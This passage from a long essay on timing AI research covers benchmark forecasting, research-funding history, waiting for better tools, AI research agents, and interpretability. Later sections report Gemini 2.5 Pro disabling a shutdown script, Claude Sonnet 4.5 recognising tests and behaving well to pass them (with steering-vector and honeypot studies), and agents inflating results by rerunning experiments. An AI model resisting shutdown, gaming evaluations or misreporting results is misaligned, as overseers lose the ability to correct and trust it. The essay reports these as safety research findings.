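The S-curve from the discussion of forecasts can help anyone planning a benchmark now. Between the dates above, the odds of a correct answer grew about fivefold a year on MATH and about 300-fold on Tier 4. For a hypothetical test of 50 equally hard problems, the curve and these rates give an estimate of the time between the best system solving one problem and solving 48.

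| Growth in the odds | Time from 1 solved to 48 solved |
|---|---|
| As on MATH (about 5 times a year) | 4.5 years |
| As on FrontierMath Tier 4 (about 300 times a year) | 15 months |

Making all 50 problems harder does not lengthen this period, because systems just score zero for longer beforehand. For the test to stay useful for more years at a given pace of progress, its builders would have to mix problems of very different difficulty. The factor of 300 is rough, because the calculation uses only two scores for each benchmark and Epoch AI revised Tier 4 between them. Even so, spending two years writing problems for a test that stays useful for fifteen months is a different kind of project from the one Hendrycks took on in 2020.

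### Two organisations and one fear

Organisations have also set their agendas by forecasts. In July 2023 OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* that AI systems much smarter than people could arrive within the decade. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling such systems. It also promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that the team had at times struggled to get computing power.

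The episode shows that a forecast-driven plan can fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the forecast. Such a plan depends on an employer continuing to fund work that will matter later while other teams want the same computers now. The four-year plan would have run until July 2027, but the team lasted ten months. Its agenda outlasted it, since Leike went on to lead similar work at Anthropic and Sutskever founded a company devoted to safe superintelligence.

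The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley, had worried about superhuman AI since long before OpenAI existed, and had responded mostly with mathematical and technical research. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute would now put policy and public communication first. Its leaders thought research on controlling superhuman AI was extremely unlikely to progress fast enough, so they would try to bring about an international agreement to halt development.

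OpenAI and the institute feared much the same thing, and both thought it might come soon. Yet within about six months, OpenAI started a large technical programme and the institute turned away from technical work. They disagreed about how much research could achieve in the time available. A better forecast of AI capabilities would not have settled this, just as a better survey would not have settled the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom. The institute was forecasting the progress of a research field, which has no equivalent of a benchmark score. Good one-year forecasts of AI performance are no evidence that anyone can forecast a field's progress well.

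The institute did have its own experience to go on. The main line of research it began in 2017 was also a bet on the future. Few researchers say publicly that such a bet has failed, but in 2020 the institute reported that this research largely had.

### Choosing the winners afterwards

Zhong picked three cases in 2023, after instruction tuning, LLaMA and mathematical reasoning had become important. A researcher in February 2019 did not know that they would. The GPT-2 paper reported experiments in translation, summarising and answering questions, and each could have inspired a different plan. To find out whether acting on forecasts is worthwhile, we would also have to count the bets that failed. If twenty groups each prepare for a different future and three of those futures occur, the success rate is 15 per cent, but someone who hears only from the three successful groups will think foresight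 is reliable.

The disappointments told here, such as Salesforce's early collection and the short life of SuperGLUE, do not fix this. They are hand-picked too.

Lists of bets written down beforehand would be better evidence. In October 2023, Li, Han and colleagues proposed more than twenty directions for doctoral research that they thought language models had left open, in *Defining a New NLP Playground*. They were writing for students whose thesis topics had just become pointless. One direction was to make models reason with the large amounts of specialised literature that scientific research requires, whereas existing tests used passages of a few hundred words. Others included keeping a model's knowledge up to date and improving models' grasp of space and geometry.

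Even with such a list, it isn't obvious how to score the bets. By 2026 AI systems were settling open problems in mathematics, so Li and colleagues were right that scientific reasoning mattered and could be improved. But a doctoral student who took their advice in 2023 was competing with the largest AI companies, and may have contributed only what would have happened anyway. To judge the advice, we would need to know what the students who followed it achieved and what they would have done otherwise.

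### Weapons, the pill and the origins of useful research

People outside AI have tried to trace useful inventions systematically back to the research behind them, to learn whether governments should fund research with a definite purpose or let scientists follow their curiosity. Their results are therefore relevant to Zhong's closing caveat about Riemann, but those results differ enormously.

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense examined what it had gained from about $10 billion of research since the Second World War. Teams of specialists studied 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, from a howitzer to nuclear missiles, for *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). They identified what was new in each design compared with its predecessor, then used interviews and files to trace who had first had each idea and tested it. They counted each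 such discovery or invention as one "event" and documented 710.

Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, summarised the results in *Science* in 1967. They classified 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from undirected science, research done simply to extend knowledge. Nearly 95 per cent of all the events began with a recognised military need.

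These figures may support forecast-driven research less than they seem to. A military need is a kind of prediction about what a future system will require, but the same study describes developers who knew what they wanted to build and could not tell what they would need to discover. The developers of LANCE, a battlefield missile, began after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, yet about 41 per cent of the events behind the missile took place after that. The final report attributes such surprises to engineers' overoptimistic extrapolation from experience, a danger that increases with more advanced designs.

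Scientists soon attacked the study, as the American Institute of Physics reported in *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* (1967). The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in the United States, then commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES, appeared in 1968. It followed five civilian innovations back as far as the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video recorder, a technique for studying unstable molecules, and the magnetic ferrites that early computers used as memory. It traced ferrites from research on crystals in 1895 to their first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. About 70 per cent of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge. Such research was most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation.

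Critics of Hindsight thought that its window of about twenty years was too short. Figures from TRACES can be used to check how much this matters. In TRACES, roughly 70 per cent of the events were non-mission research, 20 per cent were research for a particular application and 10 per cent were development. Twenty years before the innovation, 70 per cent of the non-mission events and 38 per cent of the application-oriented ones had already happened. Removing these events, and assuming that all the development work came later, leaves 43 percentage points, of which non-mission research makes up 21, or about half. The short window can therefore explain a fall in the share of non-mission research from 70 per cent to around 50 per cent, but not a fall to 0.3 per cent.

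Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each study compared. Hindsight counted only what a new weapon had and the old one did not, so it left out anything both depended on, such as Newton's laws. TRACES looked at inventions that were new to the world and stopped when each was introduced, before the years of engineering that usually follow. It also let the team for each innovation decide which events were non-mission research. Both studies counted every event equally, so the transistor counted the same as a better torpedo fin. Each agency also obtained a result that favoured the kind of research it paid for.

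Hindsight's researchers were more cautious than their headline figure suggests. Sherwin and Isenson wrote that the study did not call into question the value of undirected science over fifty years or more. According to the final report, it is very unlikely that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics and only wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could have invented the transistor.

### The dispute in medicine

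Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, thought it a mistake to base medical policy on a study of weapons. In 1976 they published their own study of the ten most important advances in treating the heart and lungs. With the help of experts, they selected and classified the articles essential to each advance. According to *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), 41 per cent of the articles reported research done without a clinical aim, and 62 per cent reported basic research.

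The more famous figure, 62 per cent, is the share of articles that Comroe and Dripps classed as basic research. They called research basic if it looked for the mechanism behind an effect, even when the researcher was trying to cure a disease. Only 41 per cent of the articles lacked a clinical aim, so at least 21 per cent must have been both basic and clinically motivated. The 41 per cent figure is therefore the better measure of how often useful medicine grew out of work with no medical purpose.

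Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the method, as published, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". They then used their own method, surveying experts to find five important advances and using databases to identify the research underpinning them. That research was typically about 17 years older than the advances, and between 2 and 21 per cent of it was basic.

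This does not refute Comroe and Dripps, because Grant and colleagues classified papers by the journal that published them. A study of mechanisms in a clinical journal would have counted as basic in 1976 but not in 2003. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into their numbers, and Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* reported that they did not dispute the main thrust of the older study. In a later email, quoted in Speaking of Research's *In defense of "the scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), Grant called the measure "too crude", though he knew of no other way to do such an analysis with databases.

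| Study | What it traced | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | Science with no assigned problem | 0.3% |
| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | Research for the sake of knowledge | about 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | Articles with no clinical aim | 41% |
| Comroe and Dripps | The same 10 advances | Articles about mechanisms | 62% |
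| Grant and colleagues | 5 advances in newborn care | Papers in basic-science journals | 2–21% |

All these studies have the same weakness as Zhong's cases, because they start from successes and work backwards. They estimate what share of useful results came from curiosity-driven work, but anyone choosing a project needs to know what share of curiosity-driven work turns out to be useful. The two shares can differ greatly. Suppose a country has 900 curiosity-driven projects and 100 directed ones, and seven of the curiosity-driven projects and three of the directed ones lead to something useful. Curiosity-driven projects then account for 70 per cent of the successes, as in TRACES, but only 0.8 per cent of them succeed, compared with 3 per cent of the directed ones.

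Starting with promising findings and following them forward avoids this problem. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2003) identified 101 articles, published in six leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. About twenty years later, 27 of the findings had led to at least one published randomised trial. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and one of those was in wide use. Because these articles all promised a practical use, the rate for research without such a promise may well be lower. Licensed treatments are not the only benefit, since a finding can help other scientists without leading to a drug.

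### Riemann's sixty years

Riemann presented his geometry in a lecture in 1854, and it appeared in print in 1868. Einstein completed the general theory of relativity in 1915, so Zhong's "half a century" is about right, and it is far outside the period that Project Hindsight examined. Riemann's work was not entirely pure mathematics, since he ended the lecture by asking whether the geometry of real space might differ from Euclid's and left the question to physics. But he could not have planned for relativity, and no capability forecast of the 1850s would have led anyone to his subject.

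Einstein also got the mathematics from Riemann indirectly. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, directed him to methods that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had since developed and set down systematically. Sherwin and Isenson found a similar pattern in weapons research, where undirected science mostly entered technology as well-established theory or through handbooks, textbooks and university courses. Individual findings rarely entered it, even after twenty years. Researchers who follow their curiosity but hope to be useful can therefore improve their chances by organising what is already known so that strangers with practical problems can find and use it.

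The history supports Zhong's third caveat, in that curiosity-driven research sometimes becomes enormously useful and nobody could have obtained some of the results by planning for them. But it gives no reason to expect this of any particular project, and the delays were typically around 17 years in newborn care and often more than twenty in TRACES. Directed research was not quick either, since Sherwin and Isenson found that even highly applied work often took five to ten years to be used in a weapon. AI research has moved faster, with only three years between T5 and Flan-T5, but someone who wants to affect the systems of the next few years can't rely on curiosity-driven research. Those who follow their curiosity anyway need another justification, such as the pleasure of finding out, which is enough for Zhong.

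Much of the most valuable science in Project Hindsight was independent of any specific weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail which problems were holding engineers back. Four bodies of work mattered to many different weapons: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also examined a sample of important contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts. In each case the researcher had disagreed with colleagues about which approach was worth trying, then moved elsewhere and found new funding. The report concluded that every field needs several independent sources of funding, which is close to what Acemoglu's theory recommends.

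## When is it better to wait?

A researcher with a good project still has to decide when to start it. If tools improve quickly enough, someone who starts next year may do the same work in half the time, which is why some of Isola's students wondered whether to start at all. In 1999, astronomers worked out part of the answer to when a project should start, using a simpler case.

### The wait calculation

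Some astronomy simulations take years to run. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked whether a group could get its results sooner by waiting to buy a faster computer. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that the group buys one computer and uses it until the job is done.

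Let *T* be the number of months the job would take on a computer bought today, *w* the number of months the group waits, and *d* the doubling time. The group finishes after

*w* + *T* × 2^(−*w*/*d*) months.

Waiting a month costs a month. In return, computers get just under 4 per cent faster, which takes about 4 per cent off the job. For a ten-month job that is less than two weeks, so the group loses by waiting. For a hundred-month job it is almost four months, so the group gains. The two effects balance when

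*T* = *d* / ln 2 = 18 / 0.693 ≈ 26 months.

For any shorter job, the group finishes earliest by starting at once. For a longer one, the best wait is (*d* / ln 2) × ln(*T* × ln 2 / *d*). For a job of 41.2 months, for example, the best wait is 12 months. The job then takes 26 months on the new computer, and the group finishes 3.25 months earlier than if it had started at once. That is a small gain for a year's wait, although the group also gets the year off.

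### Waiting for cheaper engineering

*You Should Delay Engineering-Heavy Research*, an essay from early 2025, applies the same idea to research on AI. Its author, who works on AI safety, noted that AI agents could already do coding tasks that took machine-learning researchers up to two hours, while progress on softer skills such as having ideas seemed slower. The author therefore resolved to work on bigger projects only when there was a clear reason to do them now. The essay recommends that colleagues assume coding time will fall by, say, half each year, and that before starting a project they write down why it has to happen this year instead of in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering.

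If coding time halves every 12 months, the amount of coding above which waiting helps falls from 26 months to about 17. Someone with 24 months of coding ahead would finish soonest by waiting about 5.7 months. They would finish 23 months from now, one month sooner than if they started today. Few research projects involve more than 17 months of pure coding, so waiting would delay most of them.

Even this is too favourable to waiting, because the astronomers had to keep the computer they bought. A programmer who starts today can switch to a better AI tool next month, so the work speeds up as it goes along. The project then takes

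(*d* / ln 2) × ln(1 + *T* × ln 2 / *d*) months,

which comes to about 15 months for the 24-month project. Nobody can finish earlier than that by waiting, since whatever a person would have done in the meantime still has to be done afterwards. The table compares the two cases.

| Wait before starting | Finish, same tools throughout | Months of work | Finish, newest tools throughout | Months of work |
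|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 | 15.1 months | 15.1 |
| 5.7 months | 23 months | 17.3 | 17.7 months | 12 |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 | 21.1 months | 9.1 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 6 | 29.2 months | 5.2 |

Waiting does save labour. The essay's author concedes that research isn't much like a space probe, since an AI tool can rewrite old code but nobody can upgrade a probe after launch. But the author had far more half-formed ideas than time, and someone in that position should care how many months of work each idea takes.

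Suppose a researcher has two projects, one consisting of 12 months of coding and the other of 12 months of interviews, which AI doesn't speed up. If the researcher codes first, the coding takes about 9 months and the interviews take 12, for a total of 21. If the interviews come first, the coding takes only 5 months and the total is 17. This order saves four months without leaving the researcher idle, though the coding project's results arrive later.

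Whether the saved labour is worth the delay depends on who is waiting for the results. Let *L* be the cost of a month's delay to the people who would use them, and *C* the value of what the researcher could do with a month of labour elsewhere. If the researcher always uses the newest tools, waiting pays only when

*T* > (*d* / ln 2) × *L* / *C*.

Bob's classifier for the hospital would take five months to build now. If coding time halves every year, he should put it off only if the benefit patients lose from a month's delay is less than about 30 per cent of what a month of his labour could achieve elsewhere. For a tool that nobody can use before 2029, *L*, the loss from delay, is close to zero until then, and he should start as late as he safely can. So a forecast of rapid progress can be a reason to do present-driven work now and leave much of the forecast-driven work for later, provided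 the present-driven work stays useful long enough to justify the effort.

### Half of one year's papers

The essay's author also reviewed every paper they had contributed to in 2024, asking whether that had been the right time to do the work. Conferences had accepted the papers or seemed likely to, and other researchers had cited some of them heavily, but the author judged half of the papers mistimed.

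One of these papers studied attacks that make a language model follow an outsider's instructions or reveal its own, and defences against them. Whether an attack or a defence succeeds depends heavily on how capable the model is, and the models in the paper were already out of date. The author thought that the same study would take much less work in 2026 and give more relevant results.

This is one person's assessment of their own work, and it leaves out what others were doing. Another group independently did a large part of the work in one of the papers and published it a week later, and several teams worked on ideas similar to those in another. If the author had postponed those two papers for a year, there would have been little left to do. The author would have lost the credit, with almost no loss to the world, so the papers' counterfactual impact may have been small even where the timing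 was good.

The author's reasons for acting early include influencing policy discussions and introducing new research agendas. Both depend on ideas spreading from person to person, which takes time however good the tools are. But the author would start such work early only with existing credibility or a concrete plan for reaching the right audience. Technical research has a similar problem, because even a brilliant insight from outside the leading companies may never reach their models.

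### Postponing questions

Another reason to postpone a question is that later researchers will answer it better with AI's help. *Which questions can't we punt?* ("punt" means postpone) makes this case for AI strategy, the study of how societies should handle the development of advanced AI. The field has more open questions than people to work on them, and the essay predicts that AI will eventually provide far more research capacity. Until then, it recommends working on questions whose answers people need for decisions they can't put off.

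The essay considers a time when the world can do 100 times as much strategic research as today. Its rough guess is that this is five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15. At that rate, researchers could redo everything the field produces in the next two years in about a week. If nobody faces a question until 2035, answering it in 2027 would therefore save a few days' work at most. But researchers can't wait for the extra capacity if a government needs an answer in 2028.

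The essay favors postponing work such as designing laws for coexistence with superintelligent agents or deciding how to divide up distant galaxies. It favors continuing to study how AI will change institutions in the next few years, which checks on power will stop functioning, and which early choices will be hard to reverse. It presumes that questions about later stages can wait unless there is a positive reason to address them now.

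The essay also makes some large exceptions. AI systems may become good at research within existing concepts before they can devise better ones, so clarifying the basic ideas now could stay useful for longer. Some theoretical questions may need years of sequential thought, so a hundred times as many researchers won't necessarily answer them a hundred times as fast. Because any judgement that a question can wait may be wrong, the essay recommends a brief first attempt at many of the questions it would postpone.

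The argument for waiting depends heavily, but not entirely, on the guess that capacity will grow 100-fold. If it grows only tenfold, two years of today's work would take about ten weeks later, so waiting still loses little if nobody needs the answer before then. The argument is much weaker if the extra capacity comes late, or if AI produces a lot of strategic research that nobody can trust.

### Unfinished work as a guide for later AI

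*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* draws the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast. If powerful AI arrives in a few years and people direct it to work on AI safety, they can direct it towards a line of research only if somebody has already developed that line far enough to describe it. Otherwise, they have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory could therefore be valuable as part of a prompt for that AI.

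The post focuses mainly on decision theory and "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would learn and act. Human researchers might need decades to turn these subjects into anything practical. By the argument above, they should still make as much progress as they can before AI can take over the research.

Readers replied that partial progress, even if better than none, may not be worth the time it takes. One guessed that a short timeline makes long-term theory about ten times less useful, since it takes time away from work on existing systems or policy. The same reader worried that a flawed theory might mislead later AI systems, and suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies continuing their current work.

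Other readers disagreed about who would direct the AI agents. One thought that agents inside the leading companies would take up a research direction only if the companies' leaders respected it, so theorists should work on their own credibility. Another replied that companies sell access to models close to their best, and anyone can direct those models at a favourite problem. This reply looks weaker now than it did in 2025. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that AI companies keep stronger models for internal use and run them with vastly more computing power than outsiders have. Outsiders may therefore get much less research out of the public models.

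The two essays agree more than their titles suggest, since both see value in concepts that will help people direct later AI systems. They differ mainly over whether someone needs a special reason to work on a distant problem. The case for unfinished work is strongest if AI systems are good at carrying out research but bad at choosing its direction. Several groups tested a similar claim in 2026.

### How much research AI could do in 2026

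In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data has changed too much for a model to be reliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running costs and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

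The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected errors the agents could not resolve. Yet the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed one of them, complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal existed.

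The agents had reasonable ideas, quite similar to the human researchers' initial ideas, but gave them up after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

This supports the advice to leave engineering until later, but it also shows what an unfinished agenda would need to contain. A list of promising ideas might not have helped these agents much, since they thought of similar ones themselves. They needed to know how much evidence is enough to abandon an idea, and what would count as an answer. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software,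 and saw nearly all the same failures.

A test by Epoch AI complicates the distinction between engineering and judgement. The group asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the published method, which appeared too late for the two models to know about it, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly its own method trained, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

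Newer models that had probably seen the published paper during training did better, but still failed to match it. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. An agent can evidently run hundreds of experiments without trouble and still fail to make a difficult method work. Owen and Bye also note that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

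Both models that were tested without being given the answer also exaggerated their results, by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 called this "fishing" in its own notes. A person therefore has to check everything, so waiting saves less labour than it was supposed to.

The best evidence on the effort of coding comes from ordinary software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, commits (recorded sets of changes) rose by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases (finished versions) by only 30 per cent.

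These figures allow a rough check on the assumption that coding time halves each year. The table is based on the assumptions that the gains built up steadily over the four years since mid-2022, when the first widely used tool appeared, and that a developer who produces twice as much needs half the time per unit. The last column shows the result of the astronomers' formula, assuming the same tools are used from start to finish.

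| What developers produced | Increase | Time for effort to halve | Shortest job for which waiting brings an earlier finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold | 12 months | 17 months |
| Commits | 2.8-fold | 32 months | 47 months |
| Projects | 1.5-fold | 82 months | about 10 years |
| Releases | 1.3-fold | 127 months | about 15 years |

The essay's assumption fits writing lines of code very well but greatly overstates the gains in finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use. The gains were probably concentrated in the last year or two, when agents spread, so effort may now be halving faster than the table implies. A research prototype may also need less review than a product with customers.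 Still, a researcher who expects a project to take a quarter of the time in two years should check how much of it consists of writing code.

The strongest evidence for faster change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's account, METR concluded that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

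METR had found little sign of this speedup in public records a few months earlier. For *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), it collected the history of improvements on seven problems, including chess software, text compression and the training of small language models. None showed a clear change of pace, although the discovery of mathematical results and security flaws had sped up. Anthropic may still be speeding up well before anyone else because it has enormous computing power and private models, so a university researcher shouldn't plan on the same pace.

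The faster progress in mathematics also complicates the advice to think first and code later. When the best models solved about half of the problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers, David Africa tentatively estimated that well-defined theoretical work would be automated 6 to 12 months after experimental machine learning. A lag that short gives a student little reason to hurry through proofs and leave the programming for later. Both proofs and programs are relatively easy to check, which makes it easier to train AI systems to produce them.

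Work that depends on judgement has been slower to change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a new test in which models had to design evaluations of AI for METR's researchers. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. For now, then, it is better to start by choosing the question and deciding what would answer it, and to leave work that a machine can check until later.

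### What waiting costs

People learn by doing research. The author who judged half of their 2024 papers mistimed also thought they had definitely become a stronger researcher that year, partly through that work. Skill matters even if agents later do most of the work, because someone has to recognise a bad result. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study could judge the agents' papers in detail because they had spent months on the same questions. Someone who postpones a question until an agent can answer it may be unable to tell whether the agent's answer is right.

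Ideas also spread slowly, as neural networks did in machine translation. Suppose a government will decide on a rule in three years, and new evidence takes two years to reach the people who decide, so a researcher has one year to finish a study. If the study would take 12 months with today's tools, and coding time does halve each year, the researcher would have to start in less than five months to finish on time.

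A researcher who plans to finish just in time also has to forecast the pace of progress correctly. If a tool has to be ready in 30 months and would take 24 months to build with today's AI, the latest possible start depends on how quickly AI reduces the work.

| How fast coding time falls | Latest start |
|---|---|
| Halves every year | after 25 months |
| Halves every two years | after 18 months |
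| Does not fall | after 6 months |

Someone who expects coding time to halve every year and waits 25 months will be about five months late if it actually halves every two years, and 19 months late if it doesn't fall at all. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the astronomers' calculation, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Any assumed halving of coding time is also an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Forecasts of AI have more often been too cautious, and a researcher who starts early may spend months on work that an agent could soon do in days. But that researcher at least has the tool on time, which matters because a late tool may be useless.

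Researchers can often start the slow parts of a project and postpone the rest. A reader of the post on unfinished research gave the example of ageing, where much of the work involves following very slow processes for years. A later AI system could quickly analyse measurements taken now, but it could not go back and collect ones that nobody took. Similarly, Bob could ask this year's patients at the hospital for permission to use their comments and record what happens to those patients afterwards, even if he leaves the classifier until next year.

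## Does making methods useful on today's models help with later ones?

Researchers who start now have to work on today's models, even if they aim to influence later ones. Since December 2025, researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, have argued about how to make such work apply to later models. Some want to test every method on concrete problems with current models. Others think only a deep understanding of networks will still apply once the models have changed. Results published in 2026 partly support and partly undercut each side.

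### DeepMind's change of plan

For several years, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues on that team announced that this was no longer their main goal. They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own. Most of its techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, in which large models reason at length and use tools. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when they were being tested.

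Nanda and colleagues now start with a North Star, their term for a long-term goal on the way to making very advanced AI safe. Because nobody can experiment on future models, they then look for a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. They judge a proxy by whether success on it would convince them that they had got closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and invent something more complicated only if those fail.

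Researchers may also start from curiosity, without a proxy task, but only for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks. They then look for a task that can confirm the new insight, which may be as simple as predicting how a change to the prompt will alter the model's behaviour. If they find none, the team recommends moving on or extending the period at most once.

In one of the team's own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it was told that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read its written reasoning, without needing to look inside the network, and found that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied.

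A proxy task need not be immediately useful. Nanda and colleagues distinguish their approach from applied interpretability, which aims to meet a real current need, such as catching people who misuse a model. Their own research is driven by forecasts, even though every experiment uses a current model.

They think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, may arrive within two to five years. But they would want tight feedback "even if AGI is 20 years away", because they believe that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and that researchers who can check each step get further for the same effort. If they are right, researchers who expect AGI in 2028 should work in much the same way as those who expect it in 2045. Their evidence is mostly their own experience, above all with sparse autoencoders, and they do not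 compare research programmes with and without such feedback.

### A year spent on sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite this list as a sum of a few meaningful parts:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each *f* is that feature's current strength. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all their strengths to zero for any given word. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept, so that a person could read the model's state as a short list of concepts.

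The DeepMind team worked on these for much of 2024. It measured progress by how closely the sum matched *x* for a given number of active features, and found designs that improved the match. But nobody knew how close the match had to be for the features to be useful. The team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether the idea would work.

The team learned more from practical tasks. A classifier built on a few readable features mostly did not cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text than an ordinary classifier, though the team had predicted it would. Attempts to use the features to make a model forget something also went badly. The features were useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as that a model represents internally whether it can recall facts about a given person. The team concluded that this use did not justify the effort researchers were putting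 into the method, and reduced its own work on it.

Anthropic still used sparse autoencoder features in early 2026, as one of several practical tools for examining Claude Opus 4.6. This fits the DeepMind team's assessment fairly well, since an audit is largely a search for things nobody expected.

### What happened when Sonnet 4.5 stopped noticing tests

The team's other main example comes from Anthropic, which tested its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model for misbehaviour before releasing it in 2025. The measured rate had fallen to 0 per cent. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet becoming much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

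A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then partly suppressed this recognition with a steering vector. To make one, researchers give the model two prompts that differ in whether they suggest a test, record the activations for each, and subtract one list from the other. The difference, *v*, roughly represents the idea "this is a test". While the model works on something else, they replace its activations *x* with

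*x* − *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength of the change. With the recognition weakened in this way, Sonnet misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with the model, covers the effects in longer conversations and in honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. In one honeypot, a series of emails gave Sonnet an opportunity for blackmail. The news site Transformer reported in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that the emails activated an internal feature for "fake or suspicious content", and that suppressing such features increased misbehaviour in some but not all cases.

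The 8 per cent might be misleading if the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, because subtracting it could then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues consider this unlikely but say researchers should check for it.

The DeepMind team thinks the case shows how much a simple method can do with very incomplete understanding. A vector made from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which had years of effort behind them. The work was also immediately useful, because Anthropic had to judge a model it was about to release. It was practice, too, for the harder problem of testing future models that are better at recognising tests.

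Some of this work has carried over to later models. Anthropic applied the same kind of suppression to Opus 4.5 and then to Opus 4.6. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other measures. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the results meant Opus would behave worse in real use, or whether suspecting a test was part of how it recognised attempts to misuse it.

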